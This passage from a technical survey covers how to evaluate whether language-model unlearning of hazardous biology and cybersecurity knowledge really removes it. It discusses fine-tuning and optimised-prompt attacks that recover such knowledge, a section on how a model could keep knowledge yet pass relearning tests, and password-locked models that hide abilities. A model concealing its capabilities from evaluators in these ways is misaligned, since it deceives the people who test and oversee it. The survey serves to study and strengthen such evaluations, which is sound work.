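| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 72.5% → 77.5% | 62.9% → 64.7% | 15.9 |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 60.0% → 77.5% | 64.7% → 64.6% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 26.9% → 68.7% | 47.5% → 77.5% | 61.4% → 64.6% | 30.2 |
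| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 22.5% → 25.0% | 24.0% → 25.7% | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 26.8% → 28.7% | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference left models that score about 25% on every subject, and 60 steps of fine-tuning were not enough to repair them. This makes the two methods look the most robust here when judged by the gain alone, but the hazardous facts may still be in the weights. The attack was too weak to reveal them in a model that could no longer answer questions about anything.

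Among the models that still worked, the gain in accuracy mostly reflects the starting score. After the attack, the DPO, NPO, RMU and Adaptive-RMU models averaged between 56% and 58% on the two hazardous subjects, close to the base model's 57%. The DPO model gained 24 points less than the Adaptive-RMU model almost entirely because it had lost less before the attack. The same effect may partly explain why, across eleven attacked models in the study, those whose sensitivities had moved further on hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). Methods that change a model more also tend to lower its score more, which leaves more to regain.

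### Four ways of matching

The most basic match is to give both models the same architecture and the same number of training tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so that they don't differ in size or in how much they were trained to predict text. Because the experimenter fixes both quantities before any filtering or unlearning, this matching can't introduce a bias of its own. However, it doesn't correct for damage that unlearning causes later, and a filtered model is still trained on different tokens from the base model, even if the number is the same.

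Experimenters can also compare models with equal loss on retained text, as Shilov and colleagues did by stopping the training of some filtered models early. Equal loss rules out a collapse like the one gradient ascent caused, since a collapsed model predicts all text badly. But narrower damage barely changes average loss on general text. In the Llama experiment, RMU left the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) unchanged on Wikipedia text but raised it about a hundredfold on neighbouring biology and computing text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained two versions of a small model whose general loss differed by only 0.01. Loss on biology, the field next to their target, had risen by 0.57 in one version and by 25.60 in the other.

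That suggests matching the models on the nearest permitted field, such as college biology when the target is hazardous biology. If their scores there are equal, a head start in ordinary biology is less likely to explain faster relearning. Scores on this test must start high enough for a drop to show. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% on the neighbouring biology questions but Zephyr-7B scored only 52.5%, so damage to Zephyr is harder to see. The test also needs enough questions. The neighbouring scores in the table are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions and a standard error of around 7 points.

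A more serious difficulty is that models with equal scores may not have equal knowledge. RMU lowered Llama's score in the neighbouring subject of college biology to 60%, and the attack brought it back to 77.5%, exactly the base model's score. Fifty documents can hardly have taught the model that much college biology, so RMU had probably hidden it along with the target knowledge. A filtered model might also score 60%, but because it was never trained on the relevant textbooks. The two models would count as matched before the attack, but after 60 steps the RMU model would do far better at ordinary biology.

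Finally, experimenters can choose models that score equally on the target knowledge itself before the attack. This makes their gains comparable, because both models have the same room to improve. But the models may have reached that score in different ways. A model never trained on the hazardous material may score 35% on hazardous questions by inference from ordinary biology, while a lightly unlearned model may score 35% because it can still output some of the hazardous facts.

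A match in general capability is even less informative when both scores are at chance. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent and gradient difference produced models with identical scores on hazardous and neighbouring biology and on hazardous and neighbouring cybersecurity, probably because both models gave the same letter to every question. On general questions they scored 26.3% and 25.6%. Despite this close match, the gradient ascent model regained 16.5 points after the attack and the gradient difference model regained 0.3. A score at chance can't fall any further, so it doesn't measure additional damage to a model or how easily fine-tuning could undo that damage.

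### A matched comparison of two unlearning methods

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combines equal target scores with similar general loss. The study's main results favour minor component unlearning (MCU), but the models in that comparison began the attack with different scores. To correct for this, the researchers unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with and without MCU, in both cases on top of MLP breaking and CIR. They saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data, for as long as its loss on WikiText stayed within a common limit, and ran the held-out-fact test on every copy. They then picked out copies with nearly the same accuracy on the held-out facts before the attack:

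| Target and method | Unlearning steps | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | WikiText loss (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, without MCU | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% | 1.0001 |
| Cybersecurity, with MCU | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% | 0.9991 |
| Biology, without MCU | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 1.0007 |
| Biology, with MCU | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% | 1.0005 |

On cybersecurity, matching shrinks the difference in gain between the models with and without MCU. In the main results, the model without MCU gained 17.0 points from the attack and the model with MCU gained 5.7, a difference of 11.3 points. Among the matched copies, the gains are 15.3 and 8.7, a difference of 6.6. About 40% of MCU's apparent advantage in gain had therefore come from unequal starting scores. The difference in accuracy after the attack barely changes, from 5.6 points in the main results to 6.3 among the matched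 copies. On biology, matching leaves the difference in gain at 4.0 points.

Even after matching, the copy with MCU had gone through more than twice as many unlearning steps as the copy without it on cybersecurity, and one and a half times as many on biology. Since all four copies score at or slightly below chance, the extra steps could have made the facts harder to recover without lowering the score. The result therefore supports the claim that MCU gives more resistance for the same visible forgetting and the same loss of general capability. It is weaker evidence that MCU gives more resistance for the same amount of unlearning. The matching also doesn't cover related knowledge of biology or computing, where MCU might have done more damage.

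### Bias from matching on a changed score

Filtering or unlearning changes a model's loss on retained text, neighbouring scores and target scores, but not its architecture or token count. An experimenter who matches models on any of the first three is therefore selecting them partly by what the intervention did, which can create a spurious difference.

Suppose that unlearning removes every trace of the target from a model but also scrambles its activations, raising its general loss from 2.50 to 2.60. For a control, the experimenter trains a model without the target data and stops early, when its loss is also 2.60. Both models are then attacked. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on almost any text unscramble the activations and lower the unlearned model's loss to 2.52. The same 50 steps lower the control's loss only to 2.59, because its higher loss comes from having had less training. The unlearned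 model is now more capable in general, so it learns the target faster, and the experimenter will report excess recovery even though no target knowledge was left to recover.

Chance can also bias a matched comparison. If one method usually leaves models scoring 30% and another leaves them at 24%, an experimenter who wants a pair at 24% has to pick an unusually low-scoring copy from the first method. Part of that low score is probably bad luck on the test questions. If luck on those questions has less influence after the attack, the score will rise for that reason alone, which will look like recovery. Choosing copies by their scores on one set of questions and measuring recovery on another removes this error.

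An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by damaging the control instead of searching for a match. The experimenter runs the same unlearning procedure, with the same settings, on the never-trained model, so that both models have similar damage before they undergo the same attack. The forget set is unsuitable for unlearning the control because its text could reveal facts the control is supposed to lack. Text on the same subject with those facts replaced would work better, but it is hard to produce.

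Whichever match an experimenter uses, it also helps to report the unmatched comparison and to plot general and neighbouring scores throughout the attack. If the unlearned model's general loss falls quickly in the first steps, the models were matched only at the start.

### A harmless subject as a control

Experimenters match models to get two that learn equally fast. They can instead measure how fast each model learns and correct for the difference. To do this, they fine-tune one copy of each model on the target and another on a harmless subject that is new to both models, then count the steps each copy needs to reach a fixed score.

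Let $T_N$ and $T_U$ be the steps that the never-trained and unlearned models need on the target, and $H_N$ and $H_U$ the steps they need on the harmless subject. The part of the difference that is specific to the target is

$$S = \frac{T_N / T_U}{H_N / H_U}.$$

If $S$ is 1, the unlearned model's lead on the target is no larger than its lead on anything else. The following numbers are invented:

| Unlearned model | Target: $T_N$, $T_U$ | Ratio | Harmless subject: $H_N$, $H_U$ | Ratio | $S$ |
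|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 2,000, 500 | 4 | 600, 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Damaged | 2,000, 2,000 | 1 | 600, 1,800 | 1/3 | 3 |

In the first row, the never-trained model needs four times as many steps as the unlearned one on the target. It also needs twice as many on the harmless subject, perhaps because it trained on less text, so only a factor of 2 is specific to the target. In the second row, the two models take equally long on the target, but the unlearned one is three times slower on the harmless subject. It should have been three times slower on the target too, so the equal times suggest that it had a head start there, which the damage concealed. Equal times on the target would normally count as evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

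This calculation assumes that general slowness multiplies the number of steps by the same factor on every subject, but damage may instead add a fixed number of steps. If the damaged model in the second row first needs 1,200 steps of repair and then learns at a normal rate, the right correction is to subtract 1,200 from its time on the target. That leaves 800 steps against the control's 2,000, a factor of 2.5 instead of 3. In the first row, subtracting the control's 300 extra steps gives a factor of 3.4 instead of 2. Experimenters can find out which correction fits by training both models on several harmless subjects of different difficulty and checking whether the ratio of their step counts stays constant, which means slowness multiplies, or the difference does, which means it adds.

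The harmless subject must also be equally new to both models. Invented facts are the safest choice, since the filter may have removed documents about a real subject, or unlearning may have damaged the model's knowledge of it. The harmless texts and test should resemble those used for the target, because a model might learn isolated names faster than connected explanations. The correction also adds noise. If each of the four step counts has an error of about 15%, the error in $S$ is about 30%, so a measured factor of 2 is compatible with values from about 1.1 to 3.6. Interpreting a factor of that size therefore requires repeated runs.

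Two studies of defences against fine-tuning ran part of this control, but their purpose was to test whether a protected model would still be useful to honest developers. *Representation Noising* (2024) lists "trainability" on harmless data as one of the conditions a defence must meet. The researchers fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B chat model on text-generation tasks that such models do badly before training and much better afterwards, and scored its output by word overlap with reference texts. The protected model could still learn these tasks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports a similar test on a version of Llama-3-8B protected against fine-tuning on hazardous biology. After training on economics texts, the model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions and from 28.1% to 30.1% on WMDP's biology questions.

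These results are evidence against the idea that the defences work by making a model unable to learn anything. However, they measure only how much a model learned by the end of training, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio $H_N/H_U$. Two models can reach the same final score even if one takes three times as long. Economics was also far from new to the model, which could already answer 59.7% of the questions. To use such a test as a control for relearning speed, the researchers would need to record the score throughout training and train an unprotected model on the same texts.

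Experimenters would also need separate copies of the model for training on the harmless subject and for the attack. In *Representation Noising*, an attack on the protected model became slightly more effective after harmless training on one of the datasets. Experimenters also can't simply repair a damaged model with general text before attacking it, because the repair may bring back the hidden knowledge.

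### Whether to correct for missing neighbouring knowledge

Experimenters can measure a model's general learning ability by training it on a harmless subject far from the target, such as invented economics. This doesn't correct for what the model already knows about fields close to the target. A model that has never read about cell biology may learn the economics as fast as any other and still struggle with virology papers. Whether to correct for such gaps depends on the experiment's purpose.

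If the aim is to find out whether unlearning left hazardous facts in the weights, gaps in the control's neighbouring knowledge are a confounder. They make the unlearned model appear to recover more than it does, as a forget set drawn too broadly also would. The control should therefore have as much knowledge of permitted biology as possible.

An evaluator who wants to know how much work an attacker faces should not correct for the capability difference between the models. The attacker has to start from the model as released, and if missing biology knowledge makes virology harder to learn, that added difficulty is a real effect of the filter. However, the protection depends on how hard the missing knowledge is to replace. Ordinary biology textbooks are easy to obtain, so the evaluator should also try an attack that teaches the model general biology first, and count those training tokens in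 the total.

A developer has to weigh this protection against the loss to other users who wanted the permitted biology. Feng and colleagues point out that the two may be inseparable. If the retained data carry information about the forget set, unlearning the forget set may reduce what the model knows about the retained data, and fine-tuning even a never-trained model on the retained data may teach it some of what was removed. In that case, no control isolates the target completely.

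The boundary therefore has to come from the developer's description of what to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* requires that no question in the neighbouring set depend on information the developer asked to remove. A lower score on a virology question that does depend on it is intended and shouldn't count as damage. According to the study, nobody can establish this afterwards by examining the model.

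Neighbouring knowledge probably matters much more in some subjects than in others. It mattered little in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where the strict filter slowed relearning by only 8% compared with the weak one. However, the models were small and were tested on predicting biology articles, a task that may depend less on chemistry than answering hard questions does.

Experimenters can estimate the effects of general ability and neighbouring knowledge by also fine-tuning the models on two harmless subjects, one distant from the target and one near it. Suppose a filtered model needs 1.25 times as many steps as an unlearned one to learn invented facts about economics, twice as many for invented facts about plant cells, and four times as many for hazardous virology. Then general ability accounts for a factor of 1.25 and neighbouring knowledge for another 1.6, which leaves a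 factor of 2 as the evidence about latent knowledge of the target. Someone estimating how much fine-tuning an attacker needs would still use the full factor of 4.

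## Models that learn more slowly than a never-trained model

An unlearned model may retain knowledge and still relearn it no faster than a never-trained model would, if something has made learning itself harder. Unlearning can do this by accident, as it did in the models that gradient ascent damaged. Some developers do it on purpose, because a model that is hard to train on a dangerous subject is harder to misuse.

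### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi trained models that learn a subject far more slowly than a filtered model does. Like Rathi and Radford, they targeted medicine and aimed to protect the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To filter the data, they used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. On labelled test documents, this cutoff removed 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical.

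Their method, DETER, takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages every 50 training steps, which adds only about 2% to the computation. They compared the resulting suppressed model with three others: a model with filtering alone, the same filtered model after RMU, and a model trained on text with the individual medical tokens blanked out. RMU used as many medical tokens as DETER's gradient ascent did.

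The attack fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted held-out papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered pages. The researchers searched for the learning rate that reached this point fastest for each model and averaged the results of three runs. The table covers the largest model size, and its last four columns show prediction loss before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model. For questions, this is the loss on the text of the correct answer.

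| Model (1,030M weights) | PubMed tokens needed | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10M | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token-filtered | 0.23M | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15M | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Filtered and suppressed | 2.09M | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one, and suppression raised general loss by 0.03. The factor was 3.1 for the smallest models, 4.1 for the next size and 13.5 at 521 million weights. To keep general performance comparable at the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi lowered the learning rate of the ascent steps from five times the ordinary rate to three times, and blanked out 20% of the tokens for the token-filtered model instead of 15%. The rise from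 13.5 to 20 therefore combines the effects of a larger model and gentler suppression. They also pretrained each model only once, and the three fine-tuning runs differ only in the order of the papers. Chance is unlikely to explain a factor of 20, but exactly how the factor grows with size is less certain.

The RMU result is close to a control suggested earlier, applying the unlearning procedure to a model that never had the data. RMU made the filtered model about 1.5 times slower to relearn. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the largest RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to relearn than a document-filtered model, and 13 times fewer than one trained with the medical tokens blanked out. This is probably because their RMU model still stored medical knowledge, while the filtered model given RMU had little knowledge to hide. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest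 that RMU itself slows relearning a little and that stored knowledge speeds it up by more.

### Why missing knowledge can't explain a factor of 20

The filtered and suppressed models were trained on the same filtered pages. The ascent steps may have erased some medical knowledge that the filter had missed, which would slow relearning a little. But the token-filtered model had much less medical knowledge than the filtered one, judging by its loss on medical questions, and it needed only about twice as many tokens to relearn. Something other than missing knowledge must therefore account for most of the factor of 20.

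The losses before the attack support the same conclusion. At 521 million weights, the suppressed model's loss on PubMed text was 11.1 above the unfiltered model's. A model that gave every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a total loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. If the suppressed model's vocabulary is about that size, it gave real medical text a lower probability than uniform guessing would. Lack of knowledge alone wouldn't cause this, so the weights must contain something specific to medical text that makes it improbable.

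A high starting loss doesn't explain slow relearning, though. Glarou and Jaggi also trained 113-million-weight models in which ordinary training and suppression either shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients or kept separate ones. Sharing the record raised the loss on PubMed text by 10.99, while keeping separate records raised it by only 0.47, yet the two models took 1.62 and 1.66 times as long to relearn as the filtered model. Nearly all the extra loss from the shared record disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

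The timing of gradient ascent mattered far more. In a model with 521 million weights, ascent on the same documents after pretraining made relearning only 1.06 times slower, compared with 13.5 times when the ascent steps alternated with pretraining. Larger steps in the attack didn't overcome the resistance, since the best learning rate was about the same for the suppressed and filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how suppression slows learning, and whether the models differ in the knowledge they retain or in how it is organised.

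### How a model could hide knowledge and pass the test

If learning can be made this slow, a relearning curve that matches the control's has two possible explanations. Let $N(t)$ be the never-trained model's score after $t$ tokens of fine-tuning. Suppose that an unlearned model starts from the same score, that its stored knowledge makes it relearn $h$ times as fast, and that resistance to training makes it $r$ times as slow. Its score is then

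$$U(t) = N\!\left(\frac{h\,t}{r}\right).$$

If $r = h$, the two curves are identical, and excess recovery is zero throughout the attack even though the model still has the knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the RMU model relearned biology about 6.5 times as fast as the weakly filtered one. A resistance factor of 6.5 would have hidden that speed advantage, and DETER produced factors well above 6.5.

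Nobody has deliberately built a model that keeps its knowledge but relearns slowly, and DETER achieved its slowdown factors on text with most of the medical content missing. But such a model is plausible. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a large model trained with suppression but without filtering might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep its medical knowledge. A developer could also produce one unintentionally, by trying many unlearning settings and keeping the one whose relearning curve looks most like the control's.

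The harmless-subject control from the previous section doesn't catch this if the resistance is confined to the target. Suppose the never-trained and unlearned models both need 2,000 steps to learn real medical facts, and both need 600 to learn invented facts about economics. The ratio $S$ is 1, which suggests that nothing is stored. A better control would use invented facts about medicine, such as the side effects of drugs that don't exist. If the never-trained model learns those in 600 steps and the unlearned model needs 2,400, then

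$$S = \frac{2{,}000/2{,}000}{600/2{,}400} = 4,$$

and the unlearned model has a fourfold head start on the real facts. This works only if the invented facts meet the same resistance as the real ones. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression raised loss mainly on medicine, but they didn't measure how fast the suppressed models learn other subjects.

### Three steps or ten thousand

The filtered model in this experiment caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, or two to three steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, about three thousand times as many. Both attacks used papers from PubMed and a similar amount of text per step.

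| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Medicine | Biology related to weapons |
| Weights | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining | About 21 billion tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| Removed before training | 20% of tokens | 8–9% of documents (strong filter) |
| Measure of success | Loss on held-out papers | Accuracy on questions |

Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi found that larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens. The breadth of the target doesn't obviously explain it either, since a narrower filter should make relearning easier. How the attack was tuned may account for part of the gap, because O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate, while Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest for each model.

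The measure of success is a more likely cause. Scientific papers share standard headings, citations, abbreviations and stock phrases for reporting statistics. A model trained on web pages can learn to predict these conventions from very little text, which lowers its average loss on every paper, including papers whose medical content it doesn't know. The filtered model's loss on PubMed text had been only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. If learning the conventions lowers the loss by more than 0.21, the filtered model can catch up without learning any medicine.

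Glarou and Jaggi also compared each attacked model with a fixed target, the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning, when it had not adapted to PubMed's style. If they had fine-tuned the unfiltered model on the same papers, it would have improved too, and the filtered model would have needed longer to catch up. In the notation of the earlier sections, the target was $B$ at step zero instead of $B$ after the same attack.

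Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment supports this explanation. They also measured prediction loss, but their filtered models had already trained on the rest of Wikipedia and so had no new genre to learn. Those models needed 325 to 350 steps to catch up in biology.

Glarou and Jaggi provide a more direct test. For the three smaller sizes, they stopped the attack as soon as each model reached the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, then measured its loss on the correct answers to medical and general questions. The models hadn't seen any answer options. At 521 million weights, the losses relative to the unfiltered model were:

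| Model (521M weights) | PubMed tokens | Medical questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.12M | +1.37 → +1.54 | +0.06 → +0.15 |
| Token-filtered | 0.18M | +2.64 → +2.34 | +0.15 → +0.31 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.16M | +5.35 → +1.63 | +0.24 → +0.16 |
| Filtered and suppressed | 1.58M | +5.33 → +2.32 | +0.28 → +0.71 |

The filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, but it had become slightly worse at answering medical questions correctly. The same happened at the two smaller sizes. Fine-tuning on papers may have made the model worse at answering questions of any kind, which would hide some learning. But its loss on general questions rose by only 0.09, which is far too little to hide the recovery of a 1.4-point deficit, so the model could have regained very little of the missing medical knowledge in those three steps.

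After RMU, the filtered model's loss on medical questions fell from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the 1.54 of the model with filtering alone. This is consistent with RMU having temporarily hidden what little medicine the filtered model knew. The suppressed model's loss was still 2.32 after 13 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model had needed, so its resistance shows up on medical questions as well as in predicting papers.

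The two studies therefore probably disagree mostly because they time different events. One measures how long a model takes to learn to predict medical prose, and the other measures how long it takes to learn enough facts to answer expert questions. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so another researcher could test this by repeating their attack and recording both the loss on held-out papers and the question scores. If the loss reaches the unfiltered model's level within a few steps while the scores hardly change, the difference in measures explains the disagreement.

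This also changes the meaning of DETER's factor of 20. It compares the time to undo suppression with the time to adapt to a genre, and neither is the time to learn medicine. Suppression added about 49 steps. If it always adds about that many, an attack that takes 10,000 steps on a filtered model would take about 10,049 on a suppressed one, compared with 200,000 if suppression always multiplies the steps by 20.

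A longer attack partly separates these possibilities. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models for 16 million tokens, or about 390 steps. At the end, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, so the delay was more than a short period of repair. However, the suppressed model had converged with the token-filtered model. By this measure, needing nine times the fine-tuning to reach the same text loss gave it no lasting advantage in resisting the attack, though the result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

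### Held-out facts and RepNoise

Deeb and Roger anticipated that methods designed to slow fine-tuning would defeat any test based on relearning time. Their held-out-fact test depends much less on speed, because when a model learns slowly, an evaluator can keep training or try other settings without teaching it the held-out answers.

They checked this on RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to leave less information for fine-tuning to use. They got a protected model from its developers, split the data used for the protection into parts with little shared information, and ran the attack with a much wider range of learning rates and training lengths than ordinary unlearning methods had required. With the best settings, accuracy on the held-out part matched the original model's accuracy after the same kind of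 fine-tuning.

RepNoise had therefore made the information harder to reach without removing much of it. A never-trained control would strengthen the evidence, because any leakage between the parts would have helped the control too. The search was also essential, because with only the usual settings the evaluator might have seen no recovery and mistaken the resistance for removal.

Deeb and Roger expect an extensive search to reveal stored knowledge in models treated with other obstructive methods too. They cite the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which trains a model against simulated attackers. Its own developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. However, a single RepNoise model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and DETER is a reason for caution because it remained resistant in a search over learning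 rates. A held-out-fact test on a suppressed model would show whether the ascent steps left medical facts in the weights.

### Departures in both directions

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution of relearning times, so unusually slow relearning violates it as much as unusually fast relearning does. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 models of each kind. All the retrained ones relearn the target within 0.2 million tokens, and all the unlearned ones need more than 1 million. With 95% confidence for each group, a retrained model has at most about a 3% chance of needing that long, and an unlearned one at least a 97% chance. If $\delta = 0.01$, the inequality for approximate unlearning requires

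$$0.97 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.03 + 0.01,$$

so $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 3.5. Swapping the two groups' times would give the same figure.

Slow relearning can reveal what the developer tried to remove. If a developer used gradient ascent on the sentence that dates the World Health Organization to 1948, an attacker who doesn't know the year could fine-tune one copy of the model on 1948 and another on 1949, and see which date the model learns more slowly. A retrained model with no clue to the date would learn both equally fast on average. If the suppressed model learns 1948 more slowly, its weights carry information about the answer and fail Deeb and Roger's criterion. DETER's effect spread well beyond the suppressed pages, to PubMed papers and medical exams, so it may act on the whole subject instead of on single facts, but nobody has tested this.

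Negative excess recovery is a sign that something obstructs learning, and the same obstruction could be hiding stored knowledge. An evaluator should therefore not count it as extra removal.

A developer who only wants to make misuse harder may welcome the obstruction anyway, and can reasonably claim that the model resists a given attack. For that claim, the size of the attack matters more than the ratio to a control. DETER's largest model resisted the attack for 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and they don't consider even their own 10,000 steps very many.

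## Measuring how much information the attack supplies

Relearning speed is a poor guide to stored knowledge when damage or deliberate obstruction changes how fast a model learns. An evaluator can instead measure how much information about the removed facts the model's answers contain after an attack. If they contain more than the attack could have supplied, the rest must already have been in the weights.

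Let $Y$ be the correct answers to a test, $Z$ everything the attacker used that might depend on them, and $\theta'$ the attacked weights. Then

$$I(\theta', Y) \le I(U(\theta), Y) + I(Z, Y \mid U(\theta)),$$

where the last term is the information about the answers that $Z$ adds to what the unlearned weights already hold. For data that would be the same whatever the answers were, that term is zero.

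To use the inequality, an evaluator has to convert a score into bits. Suppose that each question has four equally likely options and that the answers are unrelated to one another. To get a share $a$ of the questions right, a model needs on average at least

$$r(a) = 2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3}$$

bits per question. This is a standard result from rate-distortion theory, which deals with how few bits can describe data when some errors are acceptable. For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, it gives:

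| Score | Bits per question | Bits for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 12 |
| 40% | 0.078 | 99 |
| 53.9% | 0.274 | 348 |
| 100% | 2 | 2,546 |

The first few points need very little information, so even a small leak can produce a visible rise.

### A prompt with room for the answers

Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU model's score to 53.9% with an optimised 100-token string. Feng and colleagues applied this kind of accounting to the string and estimated that answering 55% of about 1,300 questions takes $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430$ bits. Each token is one of about 32,000, so 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. They concluded that the string might have contained the answers, which would make the attack inconclusive.

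The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high because it does not account for guessing. A prompt that gave the answers to 40% of the questions and left the model to guess the rest would produce a score of 55% with only 1,040 bits. A more efficient code, which lets the errors fall on any question, needs about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. About 26 tokens could hold that much, so the string's capacity was far larger than necessary.

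However, a string can only carry information about the answers that was available when it was optimised. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, whose answers contain at most 12 bits and give no information about the other 1,267 if the answers are unrelated. The search also tried to keep the unlearned model's activations close to the base model's, so information could in principle have passed from the base model into the string. But the objective was computed only on the six questions, so it did not reward encoding the answers to the rest.

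The more likely weakness is the assumption that the answers are unrelated. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, and a prompt needs only a few bits to make a model do this. The string may therefore have raised the score partly by triggering a shortcut like this, without supplying the answers or recovering them from the weights.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on this model using seven of the questions. The original Llama, which had not trained on the test, scored 39.9% without the prefix and 53.8% with it. They take this as evidence that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

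If the answers were unrelated, the rise would require about 250 more bits, which the overfitted model could have supplied. But the prefix may have helped the original model use its latent knowledge or exploit cues in the options. Llama started below the 46% scored by always choosing the longest option, and finished in the range that larger models reached without seeing the questions.

A prefix optimised on the original model with the same seven questions would help to decide between these explanations. If it worked as well as the prefix optimised on the overfitted model, the overfitted model's knowledge of the other answers would not be needed to produce the effect. A stronger test would overfit the model to a shuffled answer key. If the resulting prefix moved the original model towards the shuffled answers, it would have to be supplying them, since neither knowledge of biology nor exam technique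 favours them.

Whichever explanation is correct, a prefix raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning by about 14 points. So when the score of an unlearned model rises by a similar amount, we can't assume the rise comes entirely from knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

### Counting what fine-tuning supplies

The complete answer key to the biology test would fit into about 170 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used more than 100 million tokens of biology papers, and Łucki and colleagues' ten passages could contain up to 10,240 tokens. The capacity of the training text therefore rules out almost nothing when an attacker fine-tunes on text, and the evaluator has to estimate how much of the text is about the answers. The ten passages probably held few of them, but long papers on the hazardous subject may well contain more answers than the test requires. In that case,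 the inequality gives no useful lower limit on how much the model had stored before the attack.

The calculation is much more conclusive for a held-out-fact test, where the fine-tuning facts are independent of the tested ones. Suppose an unlearned model scores 60% on 157 such questions after the attack, which takes at least 62 bits of information. The fine-tuning facts supply none of these bits, but an evaluator who tries six learning rates and six training lengths, then reports the best test result, supplies up to $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits through that choice. At least 57 bits must therefore have come from the weights. In principle, 5.2 bits could raise the score of a model that knows nothing to about 35%, so this calculation could not show that a model scoring 33% had retained any knowledge.

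### Abilities hidden behind a password

Hiding an ability that a model is known to have is a more direct way to study attacks that supply little information. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

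For programming problems, the researchers had a model with seven billion weights imitate Pythia-1B, which has only about one billion. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers. One worked solution can't contain the solutions to all the others in a test of about 770 programming problems, so the demonstration must mainly have changed which existing abilities the model used.

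On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the attack required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that each MMLU example is less informative and easier to memorise. A correct choice among four options carries at most two bits, while a program can carry far more, so comparing two attacks by their number of examples can exaggerate the difference between them.

Fine-tuning also restored abilities outside the subject of the demonstrations. A model fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics usually did as well in the other areas as a model fine-tuned on 512 drawn from all areas. This often worked even when each area had its own password, though the results for MMLU varied by subject. An evaluator can therefore recover an ability without supplying examples from the area being tested.

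The choice of demonstrations still mattered. On a task that involved explaining faults in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never raised the model's score to the level it reached with the password, however many explanations the researchers used. Fine-tuning came close when they used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. A failed attack may therefore mean that the model is able to do the task but can't easily imitate the demonstrations.

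Password locking is probably easier to undo than many other ways of hiding knowledge. The locked model was recently trained to give good answers, so fine-tuning only has to remove a simple rule about when to give them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small transformers locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced locked models that were harder to unlock. On its code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered their ability, while prompting and direct changes to the activations did not. The number of demonstrations needed to unlock a password-locked model therefore can't be used as a threshold for distinguishing recovery from learning in a model that has undergone unlearning.

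### Attacks that train a handful of parameters

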